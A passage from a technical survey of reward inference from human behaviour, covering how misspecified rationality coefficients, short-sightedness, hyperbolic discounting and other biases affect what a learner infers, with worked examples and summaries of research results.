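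More accurate estimates also did not always lead to better driving. The estimated weights were closest to the true ones at a horizon of 3, but optimising them earned less reward than optimising those estimated at a horizon of 5. The estimation method also started its search from the true weights, which a real learner would not know. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but did not test this on people.

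### What a fitted coefficient can absorb

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted β̂ could make up for three of these biases (short-sightedness, extremal bias and optimism). Their simulated people chose noisily, with β = 1, according to values distorted by the bias. They again compared a default β̂ of 1 with a fitted one in the coloured grid, and added a learner that was given the exact bias.

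For demonstrations, fitting the coefficient lowered regret when the person was short-sighted or had extremal bias, though often not to the level reached with the true model of the bias. Fitting did not help with optimism, and regret rose as the person became more optimistic or more pessimistic. When the person was short-sighted and also had extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default coefficient, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with the true model. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures are too close to tell apart.

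Short-sightedness can look like noise. Suppose a person with β = 1 halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, and must choose between rewards of 5 and 2 that both arrive in three steps. She sees a gap of 3/8 instead of 3, so she picks the better reward 59% of the time instead of 95%. A Boltzmann model with no discounting and β̂ = 1/8 predicts the same choice probabilities for any two rewards with this delay. But the two no longer match when the delays differ. If she can have 2 now or 5 in four steps, the 5 looks worth only 0.31 to her, so she usually picks the 2. No positive β̂ can reproduce this, because a model with no discounting would favour the 5.

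An optimist overvalues gambles but values safe options correctly. In the earlier bus example, walking was worth 5, and waiting was equally likely to be worth 8 or 0. A strong optimist is sure the bus will be prompt, so with β = 1 she waits 95% of the time, although walking is better on average. Between two safe options, she chooses as well as anyone else with β = 1. The coefficient that best describes her therefore depends on how much luck matters under the reward she is pursuing.

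Ghosal and colleagues fitted β separately for many reward functions. The best value varied little for short-sighted people but more for optimistic ones, so a β fitted to an optimistic person on one reward function was less likely to suit another. For extreme optimists and pessimists, the Boltzmann model fit poorly with every reward function.

A stable coefficient and a good fit do not guarantee that the learner will infer the reward well. At a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted the short-sighted person closely and the best β hardly varied, but the learner did worse than one that used the correct model of her bias. Nearly every candidate reward fitted her behaviour equally well, so the fit did not help identify the true one.

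The benefit of fitting β̂ also depends on the type of feedback. Fitting helped with comparisons by short-sighted people, though only over a narrower range of discount factors, and made no significant difference for the stop button. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a false belief about the effects of actions can distort a demonstration but does not affect a comparison between two finished trajectories. If a person might have this kind of bias, asking for comparisons may work better than adjusting β̂.

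### A fixed 10 against a fitted value

The assumed coefficient explains part of why Chan and colleagues found that a Boltzmann model can be worse than no inference, while Ghosal and colleagues found it useful. For short-sighted demonstrators, the default learner came closer to the fitted one when Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default from 1 to 0.5, and fell further behind when they raised it to 5. A β̂ of 10 would probably have done worse still in their grids.

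Suppose the learner calibrates on ten of the walker's choices between rewards that differ by 3. She picks the better reward in the eight choices where both are within three blocks, and the worse one in the two where the better reward is too far away. The best-fitting β̂ is ln 4 / 3, or about 0.46. With this coefficient, the five café visits give a log loss of 6.9, compared with 150.7 for β̂ = 10. Fitting removes most of the loss, but the learner would still do better to ignore her choices at the fork.

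The tasks also differed in ways that favoured the fitted learner. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people whose errors were partly random, which suits the Boltzmann model. They measured regret, which is unaffected by many of the learner's errors that raise log loss. Their rewards were attached to colours that appeared all over the grid, so a short-sighted person could reveal how much she valued a colour through her choices among nearby tiles, whereas the walker never reveals anything about the garden. Nobody has changed β̂ alone in the random MDPs of Chan and colleagues, so we cannot say how much of the disagreement each difference explains.

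Lowering β̂ only where the bias operates would help. Horter and colleagues lower it for answers that probably reflect a cognitive bias, and they suggest that the same could be done for demonstrations. A β̂ of 0 at the fork and a higher value on nearby choices would protect the learner from the walker's mistake. But to set those values, the learner would have to know that the walker is short-sighted, and it could then model the short-sightedness directly.

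### How accurate the model has to be

Any model of a person will contain some error, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result. They measure the model's error by the relative entropy between the person's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

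The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions. It shows that, for any set of demonstrations and any model, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

Suppose someone sets a dial between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes what she wants, with values near 0 favouring low settings and values near 1 favouring high ones. The learner assumes she follows the Boltzmann rule, sees her choose 0.99 once and infers a θ near 1. She does follow the rule, except that if her θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the rule predicts to choose a setting inside a window one trillionth wide around 0.99.

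The window is so narrow that she lands in it only about six times in 10,000, and the relative entropy is about 0.01. But once she has chosen 0.99, the quirk makes a θ near 0 overwhelmingly more likely than one near 1. (Hong and colleagues use a choice of exactly 1 in their version. Their formula gives that choice a reward of 0 for every allowed θ, so the learner would infer 0.5 and not the value near 1 that they report.)

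This is a worst case in a strong sense, because the person in the theorem is designed around demonstrations that are already fixed. If the learner saw 10,000 of her choices, only about six would fall in the window, and the rest would show that she prefers low settings. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice.

Their encouraging theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters. This means that its graph always bends downwards, at a rate of at least some positive number c. The expected squared error of the reward is then at most

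(2 / c) × the model's error

With unlimited data, we can derive the bound in two steps:

1. The learner picks the reward with the highest average log-likelihood. Because of the curvature, a reward at distance d from this one must score at least (c/2) × d² lower.
2. The true reward scores lower than a perfect description of the person by exactly the model's error, and no reward can score higher than a perfect description. The distance between the inferred and true rewards therefore satisfies (c/2) × d² ≤ the model's error.

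For a single choice between two options, c is β̂² × p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of picking the better option at the largest possible gap. With β̂ = 1, the squared error can be up to 44 times the model's error if gaps go up to 3, and up to 301 times if they go up to 5. The limit rises because nearly perfect choices contain little information about the size of the gap.

The bound places no useful limit on the error in the walker's case. At the true reward, the model gives her choice of the café a probability of 4.7%, so the relative entropy is about 3. The bound then allows a squared error of 135, although the largest possible is 25. The theorem also requires the person's behaviour to respond to the reward, but hers does not depend on the garden at all.

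Concavity can fail even for someone who plans well. Hong and colleagues give an example in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the person go up supports both low and high values of θ, so a slight error in the model could move the best estimate from one range to the other.

The bound leaves out sampling error. Hong and colleagues assume that the true reward is the one that best fits the demonstrations under the correct model, so the bound is zero for a perfect model, however few demonstrations there are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that includes both sampling error and bias, and more demonstrations reduce only the sampling error. This second bound applies to people whose behaviour could be explained by a reward close to the true one. It does not cover the walker, who behaves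 as if the garden were worth nothing when its true worth is 5.

Hong and colleagues also bound the model's error for people with a false discount factor or false beliefs about the effects of actions. These bounds shrink to zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula gives an upper bound of 500 on the relative entropy. Predicting that all five actions are equally likely, when the person always takes the same one, gives a relative entropy of only 1.6.

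#### The tests on simulated and human data

Their experiments are more reassuring than these numbers, because in each one a small error in the model of the person went with a small error in the inferred reward. In three gridworlds, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction or discounted the future too heavily. In a version of Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning the task.

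According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), if we know only that a learner's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, we can infer her preferred action in each state but nothing general about how she ranks the other actions. Stronger assumptions, such as Boltzmann-rationality, allow guarantees about the whole reward function. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action, which is unlikely while she is still learning.

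For the test on human data, Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled behaviour of ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was off-centre. The learner's model of the players followed the imitation program with some probability and a near-optimal pilot the rest of the time. As the imitation program's share rose, the errors in both the model and the inferred reward fell.

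This supports the claim that better models lead to better inference, but the test made improvement easy. Each new mixture moved the model directly towards the imitation that served as the true person, and a model made entirely of the imitation would have been exactly right. Someone who adds one bias at a time to a model can't move it directly towards the true person in this way. The reward was also a single number, the position of the pad, which left little room for the model to trade one part of the reward against another.

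### When the discount factor or the dynamics are slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate's earlier theorems showed that a wrong β is harmless if the reward can take any scale. But in Theorem 3.7 they prove that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the learner has no guarantee of finding the right optimal policies. This applies to any demonstrator model in which potential shaping or redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, which includes all the standard ones.

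The cause is a pair of large rewards that cancel only under the learner's assumptions. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9. The learner can add a bonus of 900 for arriving in a square and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. These cancel at the assumed discount factor, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the new reward fits the person's behaviour as well as the old one. At her actual discount factor, the penalty is worth only 890 on arrival, so every visit to the square gains 10. If she used the inferred reward to plan her route, she might keep returning to the square for no reason.

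Multiplying both amounts by 100 would raise the gain to 1,000 per visit. Large enough amounts can make the leftover gain outweigh the rest of the reward, however close the two discount factors are.

A wrong transition probability causes the same problem. If a bus is assumed to be equally likely to be prompt or late, rewards of 1,008 for a prompt bus and −1,000 for a late one average 4, just as rewards of 8 and 0 do. If the real chance of a prompt bus is 51%, the averages become about 24 and 4.

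In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to produce nearly correct policies, but left the question to later work. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, they prove that this is not guaranteed. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 on the measure described earlier, which runs from 0 for the same ranking of policies to 1 for the opposite ranking. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, but a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards would be 0.71 apart.

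These theorems are consistent with the bound proved by Hong and colleagues. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour, so the log-probabilities are constant in that direction and c is zero. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only one reward fits best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems and that the concavity condition remains largely unexamined. They also criticise the squared distance because it counts a harmless change of scale as an error.

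### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The dial example and the theorems about discount factors and dynamics describe worst cases. They show that some person or reward would mislead the learner, but not how often a learner would encounter one. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might remove the harmful pairs, as long as the true reward stays in the set. For instance, if only one transition can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. The simulations measure average performance, but only for the rewards, biases and small tasks that the researchers chose.

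The fork example shows how much the two kinds of result can differ. Suppose the garden is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 5, and the walker sees the whole street and chooses perfectly, with a discount factor of 0.97. She prefers the garden if it is worth more than 2 / 0.97⁴, or about 2.26. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 puts this threshold at about 2.17. The two thresholds differ by less than 0.1, so the learner gets her choice wrong only when the garden's worth falls between them, which happens 1.8% of the time.

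With so few possible rewards, a small error in the discount factor does little harm. A walker who plans only three blocks ahead departs much further from the model. He goes to the café even when the garden is worth more than 2, and it is worth more than 2 in 60% of cases.

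## Replacing the noise model

A person's errors are still random in a model that corrects for similar options, as LESS does, or lets β vary between situations. Other demonstrator models make the errors systematic. Some specify a particular bias, which assumes a lot about the person, while others assume less and learn from data how the person plans. The model need not be exact, since Chan and colleagues' learner often did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength.

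### Naming the bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who give in to temptation or have false beliefs. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its value. Like present bias, hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as a reward gets close.

Suppose a woman values doughnuts at 10 and lunch at a vegetarian café at 16, with k = 1 and d in blocks. The nearest doughnut shop is eight blocks from her home, so it counts for 10/9, or about 1.1. The café is 11 blocks away in another direction and counts for 16/12, or about 1.3, so she sets off for the café. After she has walked eight blocks, a second doughnut shop is one block away and the café is three. The doughnuts now count for 10/2 = 5 and the café for 16/4 = 4, so she has doughnuts for lunch.

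A learner that allows only for noise has trouble explaining this walk, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have gone to the first shop and someone who preferred the café would have kept walking. A learner with the correct model of her discounting infers that the café is worth between 1.33 and 2 times as much as the doughnuts. If it were worth less, she would not have set out for it, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second shop.

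Evans and colleagues call this woman naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A sophisticated planner foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the second shop. In the formulas, a naive planner expects her later self to weigh rewards as she does now, while a sophisticated one expects her later self to measure delays from that later moment. Both also allow for their own future slips, so a planner who slips often would have reason to avoid the cliff path in the earlier example.

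If the longer route leads past a closed noodle shop, the woman may also have taken it because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. If she did know, her route is no evidence of how much she likes noodles. The learner therefore has to infer her rewards, beliefs, discounting and noise level together. It assigns a prior probability to every combination of values, computes how she would act under each, and updates on what she did.

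In one test, the learner was given three of the demonstrator's trips, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, whereas a learner that did not model time-inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The 0.59 figure is not far above even odds, and it rises when the prior makes high noise less likely, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

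Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the direct route and avoiding temptation highest for the longer one. Like the earlier maze studies, this is evidence only of how onlookers reason about walkers' decisions.

Because the assumptions are strong, the learner needs to observe little behaviour. A single walk put both a lower and an upper limit on the woman's preference for the café. But the computation grows quickly. Ten possible values for each of five unknown quantities make 100,000 combinations, and the learner has to compute a plan for each. If the designer leaves out a bias that the person has, the learner will attribute its effects to the listed biases, to noise or to the reward. The designer also has to decide what counts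 as a bias. Saying that the woman really prefers the café treats the undiscounted values as her preference, and she might disagree.

### Limiting how much the person computes

A single limit on computation can produce many mistakes that a modeller would otherwise have to list one by one. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a person who spends a limited, random number of steps searching for a plan, carries out what she has found, and then searches again. She might use her only key on the nearest door and later discover that she needed it elsewhere.

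The learner keeps a set of guesses about the demonstrator's goal and current plan, and extends a plan only when new actions require it. In planning puzzles with a short list of possible goals, it outperformed Bayesian IRL and handled failed plans and backtracking.

Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas (2023) infer the limit itself in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. Let π_b be the behaviour of a planner that stops after b steps of computation. For a person whose budget stays the same, the likelihood of the observed behaviour D is

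P(D | R) = Σ_b P(b) × Π_t π_b(a_t | s_t, R)

A planner that improves its answer step by step produces the answer for every smaller budget along the way, so a single run can supply all the π_b. Jacob and colleagues tested their model on navigation routes, human utterances and human chess games. The model matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets correlated with chess players' skill. The chess test measured how well the model predicted the moves of players already known to want to win, so it doesn't show that the model would infer an unknown reward better than a Boltzmann model.

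We can apply an unknown budget to the walker at the fork, who goes to the café five times. Suppose the learner considers it equally likely that she looks fewer than five blocks ahead and always goes to the café, and that she sees the whole street and chooses with β = 1. After the five visits, the learner's probability that the garden is worth 5 falls from 17% to 15%. The learner that assumed β = 1 and unlimited foresight lowered it to about one in three million.

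Further visits make the new learner more confident that she is short-sighted, which moves the estimate back towards 17%. But the learner will be slow to learn from someone who sees the whole street. If the garden is worthless to that person, five visits raise the learner's probability that it is worthless only from 17% to 23%.

Other models limit what the person knows about her situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a method by Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2020) in which a person must make an effort to find out which state she is in. The method checks whether any combination of reward and effort could explain all her choices together, so the data can contradict the model.

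*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses the robot's own planner as the model of the demonstrator. It assumes the person chooses a strategy, such as which object to move first, and then a way of carrying it out, with noise at both levels. A vision-language model generates programs that could describe the task, and the planner then scores how rational the demonstration would be under each one.

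On a two-dimensional benchmark and a real robot arm, this method succeeded more often in new scenes than methods that used similar models without such scoring. The improvement was 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. The comparison doesn't show how much the noise model contributed, because the other methods also lacked the rest of the scoring. The method also produces a description of the task rather than a reward function.

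#### Does limited foresight change the inferred reward?

Kim and colleagues' data on road crossing and highway overtaking allow a more direct check. Their method trains four policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a fixed number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the reward after that. A separate network weights the four policies according to the situation.

Two other versions help to separate the effect of limited foresight from the flexibility of blending policies. One uses a single horizon, and the other blends the same four policies with weights that stay fixed within an episode:

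| Model | Actions predicted correctly, crossing | Actions predicted correctly, overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Four horizons, weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Four horizons, weights that depend on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Blending horizons with fixed weights improves prediction by only about one or two points over a single horizon. Letting the weights change with the situation adds another three or four points, which supports the idea that foresight varies. But direct imitation predicts best without inferring any reward, so good predictions alone are not evidence that an inferred reward is good.

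The inferred reward changed little. The rewards inferred by the standard and varying-foresight methods correlated at about 0.75 on average for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly better on crossing and about equally well on overtaking. In the crossing task, both methods inferred a higher reward for walking forward than for standing still in all ten traffic situations examined, although people more often stood still in six of them. The planner in the varying-foresight model accounts for some of this waiting.

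The agreement suggests that modelling foresight helps less here with learning what people want than with predicting what they do, though it doesn't show that either reward is right. A training round also took at least four times as much computing time as with the standard method.

### Making errors repeat without explaining them

A person may also keep repeating a mistake out of habit. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, represent such consistency by assuming that a person chooses a whole policy π, with probability

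p(π) ∝ μ(π) × exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, and μ is the weight each policy has before reward is taken into account. The person then keeps the policy, so her early actions are evidence about her later ones. Under the ordinary Boltzmann rule with a known reward, the prediction for a given state stays the same whatever she did there before.

Suppose a woman walks to work by one of two routes, and always taking the longer one lowers β J(π) by 1. Following Laidlaw and Dragan, let μ be a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.2, which favours policies that nearly always make the same choice in the same state. The two models then give these chances of her taking the longer route tomorrow:

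| What the learner has seen | Ordinary Boltzmann rule | Distribution over policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 33% |
| One morning on the longer route | 27% | 79% |
| Four mornings on the longer route | 27% | 95% |

Real tasks have too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network to turn random numbers into policies, while a second network helps keep the policies varied. They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Given the game's reward, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens.

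The distribution over policies predicted human players nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other people's games. It needed no recordings of human play in advance and adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes.

Some of the advantage may have nothing to do with habit. In a simulated apple-picking task, the distribution over policies also did better with people who chose at random which way to go round an obstacle. These simulated people never turned back halfway, but the ordinary rule assigned some probability to their doing so. In another test, robots cooperating with a simulated player in Overcooked did better when trained with the distribution over policies than with the ordinary rule, but remembering the player's earlier actions made little difference.

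Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work, but they argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't find the right reward from behaviour, and that a better predictor should lead to better inference. Earlier results cast doubt on both claims. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that the Boltzmann rule can find the right optimal policies even for people whose choices it predicts badly, and Milli and Dragan's model of teaching predicted actions better without improving the inferred reward.

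In the two-route example, suppose the learner doesn't know which route the woman prefers, and always taking the preferred one raises β J(π) by 1. If she takes the same route on five mornings, the ordinary rule gives odds of 148 to 1 that she prefers it, while the distribution over policies gives only 2.5 to 1. However many mornings she repeats the choice, the odds under the distribution over policies stay below 2.7 to 1, which the ordinary rule gives after a single choice.

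This keeps the learner from counting one habit many times, but it still treats the habit as evidence of preference. If each policy always makes the same choice at the fork, the walker's five café visits count as one. With β = 1 and J measured by the value of one visit, the probability that the garden is worth 5 falls to 1.9%. That is much better than one in three million, but still worse than ignoring her. If a person does choose afresh each time, the learner discards most of the evidence.

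### Learning the planner from data

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid specifying the bias at all. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, they use a neural network as the planner. It takes a reward function and a description of the environment, and outputs a policy. If training could change the network and the rewards without restriction, almost any reward would fit. They therefore tried two sets of assumptions:

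1. The learner knows the person's reward in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then keeps the network fixed while inferring the rewards in the others.
2. The learner knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It starts with a network that plans well, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

Both approaches also assume that the person plans the same way in every task. The approach with known rewards extends calibration by fitting a whole planner instead of just the rationality coefficient.

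In tests with simulated biased people in gridworlds, learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But this gain was small compared with the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network. When an exact planner is available, using it with a slightly wrong bias may therefore work better than learning the planner. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what researchers already know about human biases. Better networks could reduce the loss of accuracy, but the learner would still need demonstrations from many tasks.

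### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Each of these models restricts how the person might plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some restriction is necessary to infer the reward, even if the learner knows the person's policy perfectly. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. One such planner produces the person's policy whatever the reward, so every possible reward is compatible with that policy.

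Here are some explanations of the walker who always goes to the café:

| What she wants | How she plans | What an assistant would do for her |
|---|---|---|
| The garden (5) more than the café (2) | Picks the best option within three blocks | Take her to the garden |
| The café (2), but not the garden (0) | Picks the best option on the whole street | Take her to the café |
| A reward of 1 for whatever she actually does | Picks the highest immediate reward | Take her to the café |
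| A reward of −1 for whatever she actually does | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Anything except what she does |
| Nothing | Goes to the café whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| To avoid the garden (−5) and the café (−2) | Picks the worst option within three blocks | Keep her away from both |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the third, fourth and fifth explanations degenerate. The fifth reverses both the reward and the planner of the first. These reversals cancel in every environment, so watching her on more streets would not help distinguish the fifth explanation from the first.

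An assistant that chooses the wrong explanation can incur a large loss. It cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a reward R or its negative, −R, is the true one. For any policy the assistant follows, its losses under R and −R add up to the largest possible loss under R, so at least one of them is at least half that maximum.

#### Whether simplicity helps

Researchers often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that it doesn't solve the problem, for these reasons:

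1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy. An explanation can't be much simpler than the policy, because a program that describes the explanation needs only one more operation to produce the policy.
2. A degenerate explanation adds only a few lines to a description of the policy, so it is among the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs. A sensible explanation and its reverse are therefore about equally simple.

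The number of extra lines depends on the programming language, so the argument assumes a language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the exact strength of every bias, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It would also have to specify which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that.

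This conjecture is less secure than the rest of the argument. If behaviour comes from a compact set of wants and a compact way of planning, describing them may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The sensible explanation would then be as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, choosing the simplest explanation would not distinguish the true reward from its negative.

#### What can fill the gap

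Under the theorem, a learner can still work out what people want, but only with some information or assumption beyond their behaviour. Tasks with known rewards rule out many bad explanations. If someone pays the walker to go to one address and later to another, and she goes to each, she isn't ignoring rewards or looking for the worst option. The learner still has to assume that she adopted the payment as her goal and that she plans the same way when nobody pays her. Since β carries over poorly between tasks, the second assumption needs checking.

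A learner could use as a prior some of the assumptions that people share about human wants and mistakes, such as the assumption that people rarely seek the worst outcome. People often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

People do not always agree, however. Joan Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risk, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments for the other side.

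The learner can also ask people what they want. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict her smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what she values, but asking her might reveal it. Speaking is also behaviour, so her answer would also fit a planner that always makes her state the opposite of what she wants. The learner must therefore assume that people are roughly honest and know what they want. Even honest answers can depend on the order of the questions.

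### Preferences and beliefs in economics

Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, a family of models used to infer preferences from sequences of choices, such as decisions to buy and sell cars. The standard version has the same form as the soft-value likelihood. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together.

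Suppose there are ten states and two actions. Behaviour provides only ten independent numbers, the probability of one of the actions in each state. The rewards consist of 20 numbers, the person's beliefs about where each action leads consist of 180, and the discount factor is one more. (The survey describes this as having "more equations than unknowns", but it is the reverse.)

Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities (rational expectations) and that the discount factor is known. This leaves 20 unknown rewards and ten numbers to calculate them from. If economists also fix the reward for one action in each state, they can calculate the rest. For example, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) study readers of serial fiction and set the reward for giving up on a story to zero.

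Suppose a reader reads chapter 1 of a story 73.1% of the time and then goes on to chapter 2 88.1% of the time. With β = 1 and quitting worth 0, reading on has a value of 1 at the first choice and 2 at the second. The soft value of reaching the second choice is log(exp(0) + exp(2)), or 2.13. With a discount factor of 0.9, the immediate reward for reading chapter 1 is 1 − 0.9 × 2.13 = −0.91, so she apparently dislikes chapter 1 but reads it to get to chapter 2.

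Now suppose chapter 1 ends on a cliffhanger, so that quitting after it is worth −1. The same behaviour then implies a reward of about −0.01 for reading chapter 1. Both accounts fit her choices perfectly, but they predict different responses if the publisher ends the story after chapter 1 and removes the cliffhanger. Under the first account she reads the chapter 29% of the time, and under the second 50%.

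If the reward is known, researchers can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some limits on the form the beliefs can take, Anderson and colleagues can infer from the directions in which players serve how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. They attribute players' mistakes to false beliefs. Reddy and colleagues use the same principle to learn what people believe about a game's controls.

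Observing people in more environments solves only part of the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, assuming the learner knows how the person plans. If the planner is unknown, a reversed reward with a reversed planner also fits the behaviour in both environments. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether their mistakes come from false beliefs or an inability to optimise.

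### Choosing a model

A fitted β is the natural starting point because it needs little data and computation. The earlier checks, such as repeating choices and varying the size of the gap, show whether the errors have a pattern that justifies one of these alternatives:

| Alternative | What it needs | When it is worth the cost | When to keep a fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the bias | A short list of plausible biases and enough computation to try their combinations | A known bias predicts the recurring mistakes | Nobody can say which bias is at work, or whether it is a mistake at all |
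| Limit computation | A planner that resembles the person's, and problems that require different amounts of foresight | Mistakes become more common as consequences become more distant | The important consequences are all near |
| Use a distribution over policies | A known reward and heavy computation before use | The aim is to predict or assist someone with stable habits | The aim is to infer the reward, which nobody has tested with this model |
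| Learn the planner | Many tasks with known rewards, or a person who is close to optimal, and the same way of planning throughout | The bias is unknown and such data already exist | There are few tasks, or the network plans much less accurately than an exact planner |

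## Acting on a reward inferred with a doubtful coefficient

Even careful calibration leaves uncertainty about β. In the earlier worked case, ten choices gave a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 2.9. A machine that acts for the person must still choose an action, and the best action can depend on how it handles that uncertainty.

### Three rules for buying a ticket

Suppose an assistant can buy a woman tickets for her journey to work. On five mornings she took the tram three times and the bus twice. The assistant considers two hypotheses, that the tram is worth one unit more to her than the bus or one unit less, and starts with even odds. Its options have these values:

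| Option | If she prefers the tram | If she prefers the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Season ticket for the tram | 3 | −8 |
| Weekly ticket for the tram | 1 | −1 |
| No ticket | 0 | 0 |

The simplest rule is to fix β̂ and choose the option with the highest average reward under the posterior. With β̂ = 5, the assistant is 99.3% sure that she prefers the tram, as in the earlier example of three choices against two. A season ticket is then worth 2.9 on average, so the assistant buys one.

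A more careful assistant averages over β as well. Suppose it starts with β equally likely to be 0.5 or 5. Someone with β = 5 would hardly ever split five choices three to two, so the probability of that value drops to 0.08%, and the probability that she prefers the tram is 62%. The season ticket now loses 1.1 on average and the weekly ticket gains 0.25, so the assistant buys the weekly one. It has to average the inferences it makes under each value of β, because putting the average coefficient of 2.75 into the Boltzmann rule would give 94% and lead it to buy the season ticket again.

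If the assistant's priors are right, no other rule gets more reward on average. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove this for a robot whose decisions don't affect later ones and whose reward is a weighted sum of features. Such a robot needs only the posterior mean of the weights. The tram example also depends on fixing the gap at one unit, because the choices alone can't separate β from the gap.

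The assistant can also guard against bad cases by using conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Bajgar and colleagues mention. CVaR scores an option by its average result in the worst part of the posterior, say the worst 10%. If the probability that she prefers the tram is 62%, she prefers the bus in all of the worst 10% of cases, so any ticket loses and the assistant buys nothing. If it knew that β was 0.5, it would buy the weekly ticket only after she had taken the tram at least six more times than the bus.

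Guarding against the worst cases doesn't correct for a wrong β̂. With β̂ fixed at 5, the posterior contains so few bad cases that the season ticket still scores 2.3 on its worst 10%. The assistant should therefore average over β first, and also guard against the worst cases when a loss would be hard to undo.

### Lowering β when a prediction fails

A machine can also keep revising β while it watches. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this for a small drone that shares a room with a walking person. The drone assumes that she heads for a known goal by the shortest path, with Boltzmann noise. It keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. When she makes movement u_t from position x_t, it applies Bayes' rule:

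b_t+1(β) = P(u_t | x_t, β) × b_t(β) / Σ_β′ P(u_t | x_t, β′) × b_t(β′)

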